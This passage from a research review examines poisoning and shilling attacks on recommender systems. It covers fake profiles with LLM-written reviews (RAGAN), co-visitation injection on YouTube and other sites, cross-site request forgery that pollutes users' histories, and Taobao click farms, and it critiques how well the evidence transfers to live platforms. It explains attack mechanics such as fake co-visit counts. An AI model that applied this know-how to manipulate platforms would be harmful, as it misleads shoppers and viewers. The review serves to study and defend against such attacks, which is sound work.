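A user with the vector (2, 0.5) and an item with the vector (1.5, 1) have a score of 3.5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−0.5, 2) and (−1, 1.5), and the score is still 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. Rotating every user and item vector in a model by the same angle leaves every score, and therefore every recommendation, unchanged. The rotation in this example moves the pair of vectors a distance of about 3.9, which is about 77 times the ε of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues use.

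WRMF's training error depends on the scores and the lengths of the user and item vectors, and rotating all the vectors together changes neither. Two training runs with different starting values can therefore produce very different vectors and still recommend the same items.

The permitted distance is also tiny for a real model. With 64 entries per vector, a WRMF model of MovieLens-1M would have about 590,000 parameters. A total shift of 0.05 spread evenly over them would change each by less than 0.0001, which is probably far less than retraining the same model would change them.

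The bound compares two sets of parameters in one scoring formula, so it also doesn't cover a graph model victim whose formula differs from the surrogate's. LightGCN, for example, averages its stored vectors over the network before computing scores, and would rank items differently from the surrogate even if their stored vectors were identical.

The argument could be repaired in part. Since rotations don't affect the attack loss, the victim would only need to be close to the surrogate after the best possible rotation, and for LightGCN one could compare the averaged vectors. Xie and colleagues assume the two models are close and don't measure the distance in either of these ways. They do plot the attack loss at 400 points around the surrogate and find a smoother surface with SharpAP. This suggests that the attack tolerates random shifts in the surrogate's parameters, but it isn't evidence that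 other recommenders lie within that region. The evidence for SharpAP is therefore its measured hit rates, to which the bound adds little.

### Fake profiles with written reviews

Some recommenders learn from review text as well as ratings. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose RAGAN, an attack that generates a review for every rating in a fake profile.

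RAGAN starts from real profiles of people who rated items similar to the target. A neural network reproduces their ratings, and RAGAN gives the target the highest rating. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes the reviews. The prompt for each review includes three genuine example reviews from similar-looking items with the same star rating, and an instruction to write in a particular style, such as that of someone concerned about price. A review-based surrogate recommender estimates how well the profiles promote the target, and a detector estimates how fake they look. RAGAN uses both estimates to adjust the profiles.

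The table shows HR@10 when fake accounts equal 3% of users. R-Trojan is an earlier attack that uses GPT-2, an older language model, to generate reviews. PGA, the 2016 attack by Li and colleagues, is tailored to matrix factorization. NCF is a neural-network recommender.

| Dataset | Victim model | Random profiles | PGA | R-Trojan | RAGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon musical instruments | WRMF | 26.5% | 39.0% | 55.3% | 63.1% |
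| Amazon musical instruments | NCF | 15.0% | 16.3% | 33.8% | 42.1% |
| Amazon musical instruments | LightGCN | 6.0% | 8.9% | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Yelp | WRMF | 9.4% | 10.8% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| Yelp | NCF | 7.8% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 20.4% |
| Yelp | LightGCN | 1.4% | 2.5% | 9.3% | 13.1% |

RAGAN did best on every model, including in a third test on car products. The comparison includes no hit rates without an attack, so we can't calculate how much each attack raised them. The datasets are also very easy to influence. The musical instruments data has 1,429 users, and the average item has 11 ratings. A 3% budget adds 43 ratings to the target, which helps explain why even random profiles reached a quarter of users on WRMF.

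None of the three victim models in the table uses reviews, so the text can affect their rankings only by changing which ratings RAGAN selects while planning on its surrogate, a recommender that does use reviews. Without the surrogate's feedback, RAGAN's hit rate on LightGCN fell from 25.7% to 14.1% on musical instruments and from 13.1% to 6.5% on Yelp. Planning on the surrogate therefore carried over to models that don't use reviews.

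In recommenders that use reviews, the target items had a hit rate of zero before the attack. The table shows their HR@10 after the attack for DeepCoNN++, which RAGAN used as its surrogate, and for DeepCoNN, an older model of the same family.

| Dataset | Accounts at 3% | DeepCoNN++ (surrogate) | DeepCoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 43 | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| Car products | 88 | 63.1% | 46.2% |
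| Yelp | 48 | 45.0% | 26.0% |

The attack's hit rates on DeepCoNN are between 58% and 76% of those on the surrogate. With a budget of 0.5%, or seven accounts, it still reached a third of users on DeepCoNN with the musical instruments data, while R-Trojan reached 12%. Few other attacks in this field reach such a large share of users with so few accounts, but the result would need testing in a larger catalogue before it could be expected to hold there.

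Yang, Li and colleagues say that PGA fails to transfer to neural recommenders. On the musical instruments dataset, its advantage over random profiles was 12.6 percentage points on WRMF, 1.4 on NCF and 2.9 on LightGCN. But random profiles also did much worse on LightGCN than on WRMF, so part of the drop comes from LightGCN being harder to influence. PGA did about 50% better than random profiles on both models.

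PGA's results in Xie and colleagues' experiments also depend on the dataset. On MovieLens-1M, PGA raised HR@20 by 0.58 percentage points on WRMF and 0.17 on LightGCN, which fits the claim of poor transfer. On Gowalla, the gains were 0.09 points on WRMF and 0.58 on LightGCN, so the attack did over six times better on the model it wasn't tailored to. Knowing which model an attack was tailored to therefore isn't enough to predict where it will work.

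### Changing the data as well as the model

Hiding part of the data from the attacker is a limited test of transfer between datasets. When RAGAN could use only half the interaction records, its HR@10 on LightGCN fell from 25.7% to 22.0% on musical instruments and from 13.1% to 11.6% on Yelp. Across all five victim models, the loss was between 1 and 5 percentage points. With half the data, RAGAN still did better than R-Trojan with all of it.

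In the IndirectAD tests, Mao and colleagues also combine a change of model with missing data by training their WRMF surrogate on half of the users and the victim model on all of them. They see this as a stand-in for an attacker with an old public dataset, although both halves come from the same collection. The table shows the percentage-point gain in HR@20 over no attack, with a 0.1% budget.

| Dataset | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
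|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1.14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Arts | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Steam | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The attack lost most of its effect on ItemAE with the Arts data and on both neural networks with MovieLens-1M, although Mao and colleagues say it transfers without significant loss. Its better results on Steam don't show an advantage, because the percentages suggest a target group of about 847 people, of whom the attack reached seven on WRMF and eight on each of the other two models.

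Researchers can also test whether a method works on several datasets when the attacker plans it separately for each. This is a weaker test than transfer between datasets, since no profile or surrogate is carried over. In the comparison from RecAD, the library by Wang, Ye and colleagues, methods often fail even this test. The table gives HR@10.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|
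| None | 0.50% | 1.14% | 0% |
| Segment | 0.69% | 0.57% | 3.97% |
| WGAN (general-purpose generator) | 0.23% | 1.43% | 16.46% |
| RevAdv | 0.78% | 1.87% | 4.41% |
| AUSH | 0.71% | 1.35% | 5.83% |
| Leg-UP (successor to AUSH) | 0.94% | 0.68% | 18.47% |

Leg-UP did best on MovieLens-1M and Amazon games but lowered the hit rate on Yelp, while RevAdv and AUSH raised it on all three datasets. Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute Leg-UP's inconsistent results to unstable training, because it trains three models at once. An attacker who tested Leg-UP only on public Amazon data could wrongly expect it to work on Yelp.

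Copying profiles from another service does involve a change of data, but the experiments described earlier depend on films that both services carry. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) also addresses attacks across systems. Yang, Li and colleagues cite it when they argue that existing attacks are still far from practical.

### Transfer by type of attack

The last column of the table lists the questions the named experiments don't answer. It doesn't cover attacks on live services, which involve different methods and evidence.

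| Attack | What changed between source and victim | What survived | What these experiments leave untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe (segment attack in RecAD) | The dataset, with a new profile for each | A higher hit rate on two datasets and a lower one on Yelp | Other victim models |
| RevAdv, planned on WRMF | The model | Relative gains of 5% to 67% on other models, compared with 13% to 21% on WRMF | Victims trained on other users' data |
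| RevAdv with SharpAP | The model | Relative gains of 15% to 115% on other models, compared with 19% to 28% on WRMF | Victims trained on other users' data; whether the models' parameters are close |
| IndirectAD | The model, and half of the users | Between about 14% and 114% of the gain on WRMF with a 0.1% budget | Planning with data from an unrelated platform |
| RAGAN | The model, the use of reviews and, in some tests, half of the data | HR@10 of 13% to 63% on models that ignore reviews | Gains over no attack on those models; large catalogues |
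| Copied profiles (CopyAttack) | The service and its users | HR@20 of 26% to 27%, probably against 100 sampled items | Items that exist on only one service |
| Edited pictures (AUV-Fusion) | The image encoder and the recommender | A large advantage over the best alternative in one of four tests | Gains over the unedited picture |
| Edited titles and pictures (C3H) | The language model and image encoder | HR@20 of 12%, 10% and 19% on Qwen2-VL, where chance is about 20% | Ranking against a full catalogue |
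| Edited covers and titles (REAP, planned on a surrogate) | The recommender | A gain of 24.0 points in rank, compared with 32.0 when the attacker could query the victim | How often the video reaches a top ten |

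## Evidence from live platforms and real users

Some evidence about live services comes from experiments, in which researchers manipulate a real service on a small scale and record how its recommendations change. The rest comes from observational studies, in which they look for other people's manipulation in a platform's data. An attack that works in an experiment may not be one that anyone uses, and researchers can find widespread fraud without showing that it changed any recommendations.

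*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* states that researchers have carried out successful shilling attacks on YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp. It cites two experiments. One added false entries to the histories of existing accounts, and the other made items look as if people often viewed them together. Neither injected fake rating profiles, so they don't confirm that the fixed recipes or the optimized profiles work on a live service.

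### Adding to a person's own history

A web page can make a visitor's browser send requests to another site, a technique known as cross-site request forgery. If the visitor is logged in to that other site, the site may record the request as the visitor's own action. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues used this technique to pollute people's histories on three services.

When Xing and colleagues tested YouTube, it displayed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video, at most two of which depended on the viewer's history. They drew 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and chose 25 target videos from each. They added related videos to the history of a new account and then opened 114 other videos. For all 100 channels, target videos filled both personalized places every time.

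A new account is the easiest to manipulate because it has no other history to compete with the false entries. The researchers also tested 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, using 15 videos from a channel with 3,552 subscribers. Fourteen volunteers (64%) saw a target beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. Longer histories seemed to protect accounts more, but one account with almost 3,500 earlier views still displayed a target nearly 80% of the time.

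On Amazon, the attack put about 78% of 3,200 best-selling products on the homepage of a new account. It worked less well for unpopular products. Amazon based four homepage lists on recently viewed products and a fifth on the latest search. The fifth list displayed the top results for that search, so a forged search for a product's name would bring it up. This part of the test shows that Amazon accepted forged requests, but it provides little evidence of how easily an attacker can mislead a trained model.

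On Google Search, forged searches promoted 729 of 2,136 web pages. A page counted as promoted if it started in the top ten results and rose at least one place, or started lower and reached the first page. The effect lasted for at most four searches or ten minutes. An attack on Google's long-term record of a person's searches succeeded much less often, but its effects lasted longer. After 60 more searches, 72 of 100 promoted pages had kept their gains.

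Each false entry affects only one person, as in Yue and colleagues' profile pollution tests, but here that person first has to visit the attacker's page. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that a service could block the attack by accepting only requests with a token it had issued. But this would also stop the service from collecting data about what people do on other sites.

### Making two items look related

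Yang and Gong, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". These lists are the same for many visitors, so one successful change can reach everyone who opens the page. The services build them from co-visits, which are cases where somebody views two items in the same session. According to the YouTube publication that Yang and Gong cite, the site scored a pair of videos as

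similarity = co-visits / (views of the first video × views of the second)

Suppose the last video in a list has 3,000 views and 60 co-visits with the video on the page, known as the anchor. The anchor's views are the same for every candidate and don't affect the order, so the last video's score is effectively 60/3,000 = 0.02. A target video with 500 views needs 11 fake co-visits to beat it, because 11/(500 + 11) is just over 0.02. A target with 5,000 views needs 103. Unpopular videos are therefore easier to promote, although YouTube excluded videos with too few views.

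Yang and Gong tested the attack for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, trying to promote 20 items and demote 20 on each. A single computer made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours on YouTube and eBay and 3,000 on Amazon and Yelp, which comes to about 100,000 over the three weeks at the lower rate. The recommendation lists changed after one or two days, so an attacker could see what had worked and adjust the next round.

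On YouTube, the average promoted video entered the top nine suggestions for more than 200 other videos. On Yelp, where each list had only three places, the average promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others. LinkedIn profiles gained about 15 appearances in recommendation lists. Demoting an item took more fake visits than promoting one, because the attacker had to promote several other items to push the target off the list.

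The 200 YouTube videos had more than 600,000 views in total, an average of about 3,000 each, but these were past views and don't show how many people saw the target after the attack. The researchers also chose anchors in the same category as the target or with similar keywords, so some targets might have entered the anchors' recommendation lists without the attack. They describe no comparison with similar items they didn't attack.

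The attack worked less well on eBay, which didn't display an item's view count. Yang and Gong had to estimate it and wasted some fake visits. eBay also gave more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers opened ten accounts. In their simulations, an attacker who saw only the recommendation lists still achieved almost a third of the effect of one with full knowledge. They suggest that sites such as YouTube display a range instead of an exact view count.

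### A later test of both attacks

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested both kinds of attack again in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*. Their attacker controls a Wi-Fi hotspot, router or proxy server and alters unencrypted web pages as they pass through, so that the visitor's browser opens chosen items in the background.

For ethical reasons, the researchers used their own accounts and an automated program instead of other people's browsers. They chose one anchor for each target, and the table shows how many targets entered their anchor's list. Visits without an account could change the list for everyone, but for logged-in visits the researchers checked only the list that the same account saw.

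| Service | List changed for everyone | List changed for the account used |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average over nine accounts |
| 360 App Market (Chinese app store) | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao (Chinese shopping site) | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

On YouTube, Yang and Gong succeeded with more than half of their anchors, compared with 7% in the later test. This doesn't show that YouTube had fixed the problem, because the anchors were different. Yang and Gong used anchors with 500 to 10,000 views and replaced those on which the attack failed. The anchors in the later test averaged 2.43 million views, and the seven successful ones averaged 75,700. Yelp's apparent improvement is also uncertain, because Yang and Gong used several registered accounts there.

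The attack on Taobao had a 30% success rate but less practical effect than that figure implies, because few shoppers would have seen the altered recommendation lists. The anchor products had sold an average of 2.4 units, and those on which the attack succeeded had sold an average of 0.8. In the 360 App Market, by contrast, the anchors on which the attack succeeded averaged over 14 million downloads.

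Zhang and colleagues also tried likes and short comments from nine YouTube accounts. The likes and comments promoted 15 of 100 targets for everyone, while anonymous views promoted seven. They conclude that likes and comments are much more effective, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the two tests used different videos.

On Taobao's personalized homepage, none of 50 targets appeared in 100 checks. Zhang and colleagues believe Taobao used this space for products it wanted to promote. If so, the attack failed because the homepage responded little to people's histories, and most recommenders couldn't copy that defence.

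All three experiments describe services as they were in 2019 or earlier. Their success rates can't be applied to the same services today.

### Real people acting together

Attackers can also create false links between items without fake accounts. Xing and colleagues uploaded two three-minute videos to a new YouTube channel and asked volunteers to watch one after the other. With only 65 and 68 views, the videos were related closely enough in YouTube's system that adding the first to an account's history made YouTube recommend the second. In those accounts, the second video was the top suggestion beside 80 of the 114 test videos.

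For this, the organizers only had to know that YouTube linked videos that people watched in succession. They didn't need its training data, its model or other users' histories. New videos also suited the method, because they had no earlier views to dilute the link.

These volunteers have ordinary histories and use their own devices, so a detector would have little evidence except that many of them viewed the same two items close together.

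It is also less clear that the platform should discard the volunteers' views, since 60 volunteers are separate people who really watched the videos, unlike one person posing as 60 by opening multiple accounts. The dispute over mass blocking on Twitter raised a similar question. Paid participation is easier to classify as fraud, although the accounts may look just as genuine.

### Fake clicks on Taobao

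*Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails". Fraudsters click on popular products and on a low-quality one, so that the recommender treats them as related and shows the low-quality product to more shoppers. This is essentially the attack that Yang and Gong staged. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for Taobao's owner, Alibaba, call it a common fraud on Taobao in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* and say that groups of crowd workers usually carry out such attacks.

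In an example from Yu and colleagues, three accounts each click on the same three popular products and the same low-quality one. A detector can find such groups by repeatedly removing any account that clicked on fewer than four products and any product clicked on by fewer than three of the remaining accounts. This keeps the three fraudsters and their four products but removes a shopper who clicked on two products.

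A busy genuine shopper can also survive this filter, so Yu and colleagues run it with many thresholds and feed the results into a neural network, along with account and product information and some labelled examples of fraud. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alarms that are correct, at least 13.83% higher than that of existing methods on this attack.

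According to the University of Technology Sydney's *Industry Showcase*, a click-farm detector developed with Alibaba went into use for the 2017 Double 11 shopping festival. The detector searched a network of more than ten billion transactions and increased recall, the share of fraud caught, by 40%. The university is describing its own project, and the ten billion figure includes all the transactions searched, not just fake ones.

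These sources are good evidence that people try to manipulate Taobao with fake clicks, but weaker evidence about recommendations, because fake clicks can serve other purposes. *Online E-Commerce Fraud*, for example, describes merchants who use fake visits and purchases to improve their position in search results. Detecting a fake click also doesn't show which ranking, if any, it changed.

### Training with and without fraudulent reviews

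*Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?* (Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera, 2018) estimated the effect of fraud by training a matrix factorization recommender twice on reviews from Amazon and Yelp, once with all the data and once without the suspected fraudsters. The prediction shift in the table is the average change in predicted ratings, in stars. The error is the typical difference between predicted and actual ratings for users who weren't suspected.

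| | Amazon beauty | Amazon health | Yelp hotels | Yelp restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per user | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suspected fraudsters | 3.3% | 4.1% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Prediction shift | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Error with suspected fraudsters | 0.871 | 1.056 | 1.124 | 1.039 |
| Error without them | 0.901 | 1.053 | 1.125 | 1.034 |
| Other users with worse recommendations because of fraud | 0.7% | 5.6% | 4% | 26.6% |

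The observed shifts are much smaller than the 0.5 to 1.5 stars that Shrestha and colleagues cite from simulated attacks, and they argue that shifts this small can't promote or demote a product. But an average can hide a large effect on a few items. If six of the 129 restaurants moved by a full star and the rest by 0.09, the average would still be 0.13. Simulations usually measure the shift only for the target items, and the paper doesn't specify which items its average covers.

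The fraud had the largest effect on genuine users who nearly always agreed with the majority about a product and on those who often disagreed. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that obvious fraudsters, whose ratings differ from the majority's, mislead the first group, while fraudsters who imitate ordinary reviewers mislead the second, whose tastes are unusual.

The labels are uncertain, particularly on Amazon, where the study labels reviewers as fraudsters if they gave a product four or five stars in a review that at most 40% of voters found helpful. An honest customer could meet this definition by writing one unhelpful positive review. On Yelp, a suspected fraudster is anyone with at least one review that Yelp's filter had removed from normal display.

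Removing these people also removes genuine information, and retraining on different data will make predictions worse for some users and better for others. The study doesn't include a comparison that removes the same number of randomly chosen users, so it can't separate the effect of fraud from the effect of having less data. Most users had also rated only one or two items, which gives matrix factorization little to learn from. A small effect on such sparse data doesn't imply that a recommender with long user histories would be safe.

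The Yelp results also don't describe what Yelp's visitors saw, because Yelp had already filtered out the suspicious reviews. The researchers put them back to see how the reviews would affect their own recommender.

### From proven fraud to changed recommendations

Claims about past attacks on companies often cite fraud without showing that it affected a recommender. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* states that Sony, Amazon and eBay have reported suffering from shilling attacks. In the best-known Sony case, however, the company itself deceived the public. Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from critics who didn't exist. This was false advertising, which doesn't require a recommender.

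A fake click affects shoppers only if the platform keeps it in the training data, the model learns enough from it to raise the product's ranking, and the product rises far enough for people to see it. Even then, someone who buys the product might have bought it anyway. The live experiments found changes in recommendation lists but didn't measure whether people clicked or bought more.

A platform could test the effect of fake interactions by training its model with and without those it has identified and comparing the recommendations. Outsiders can't run this test because they lack the click logs, the fraud labels and a record of which interactions the platform discarded before training, none of which are included in published ranking code. The number of accounts a platform has removed doesn't measure the effect, because it includes accounts that had no effect and leaves out those that escaped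 detection.
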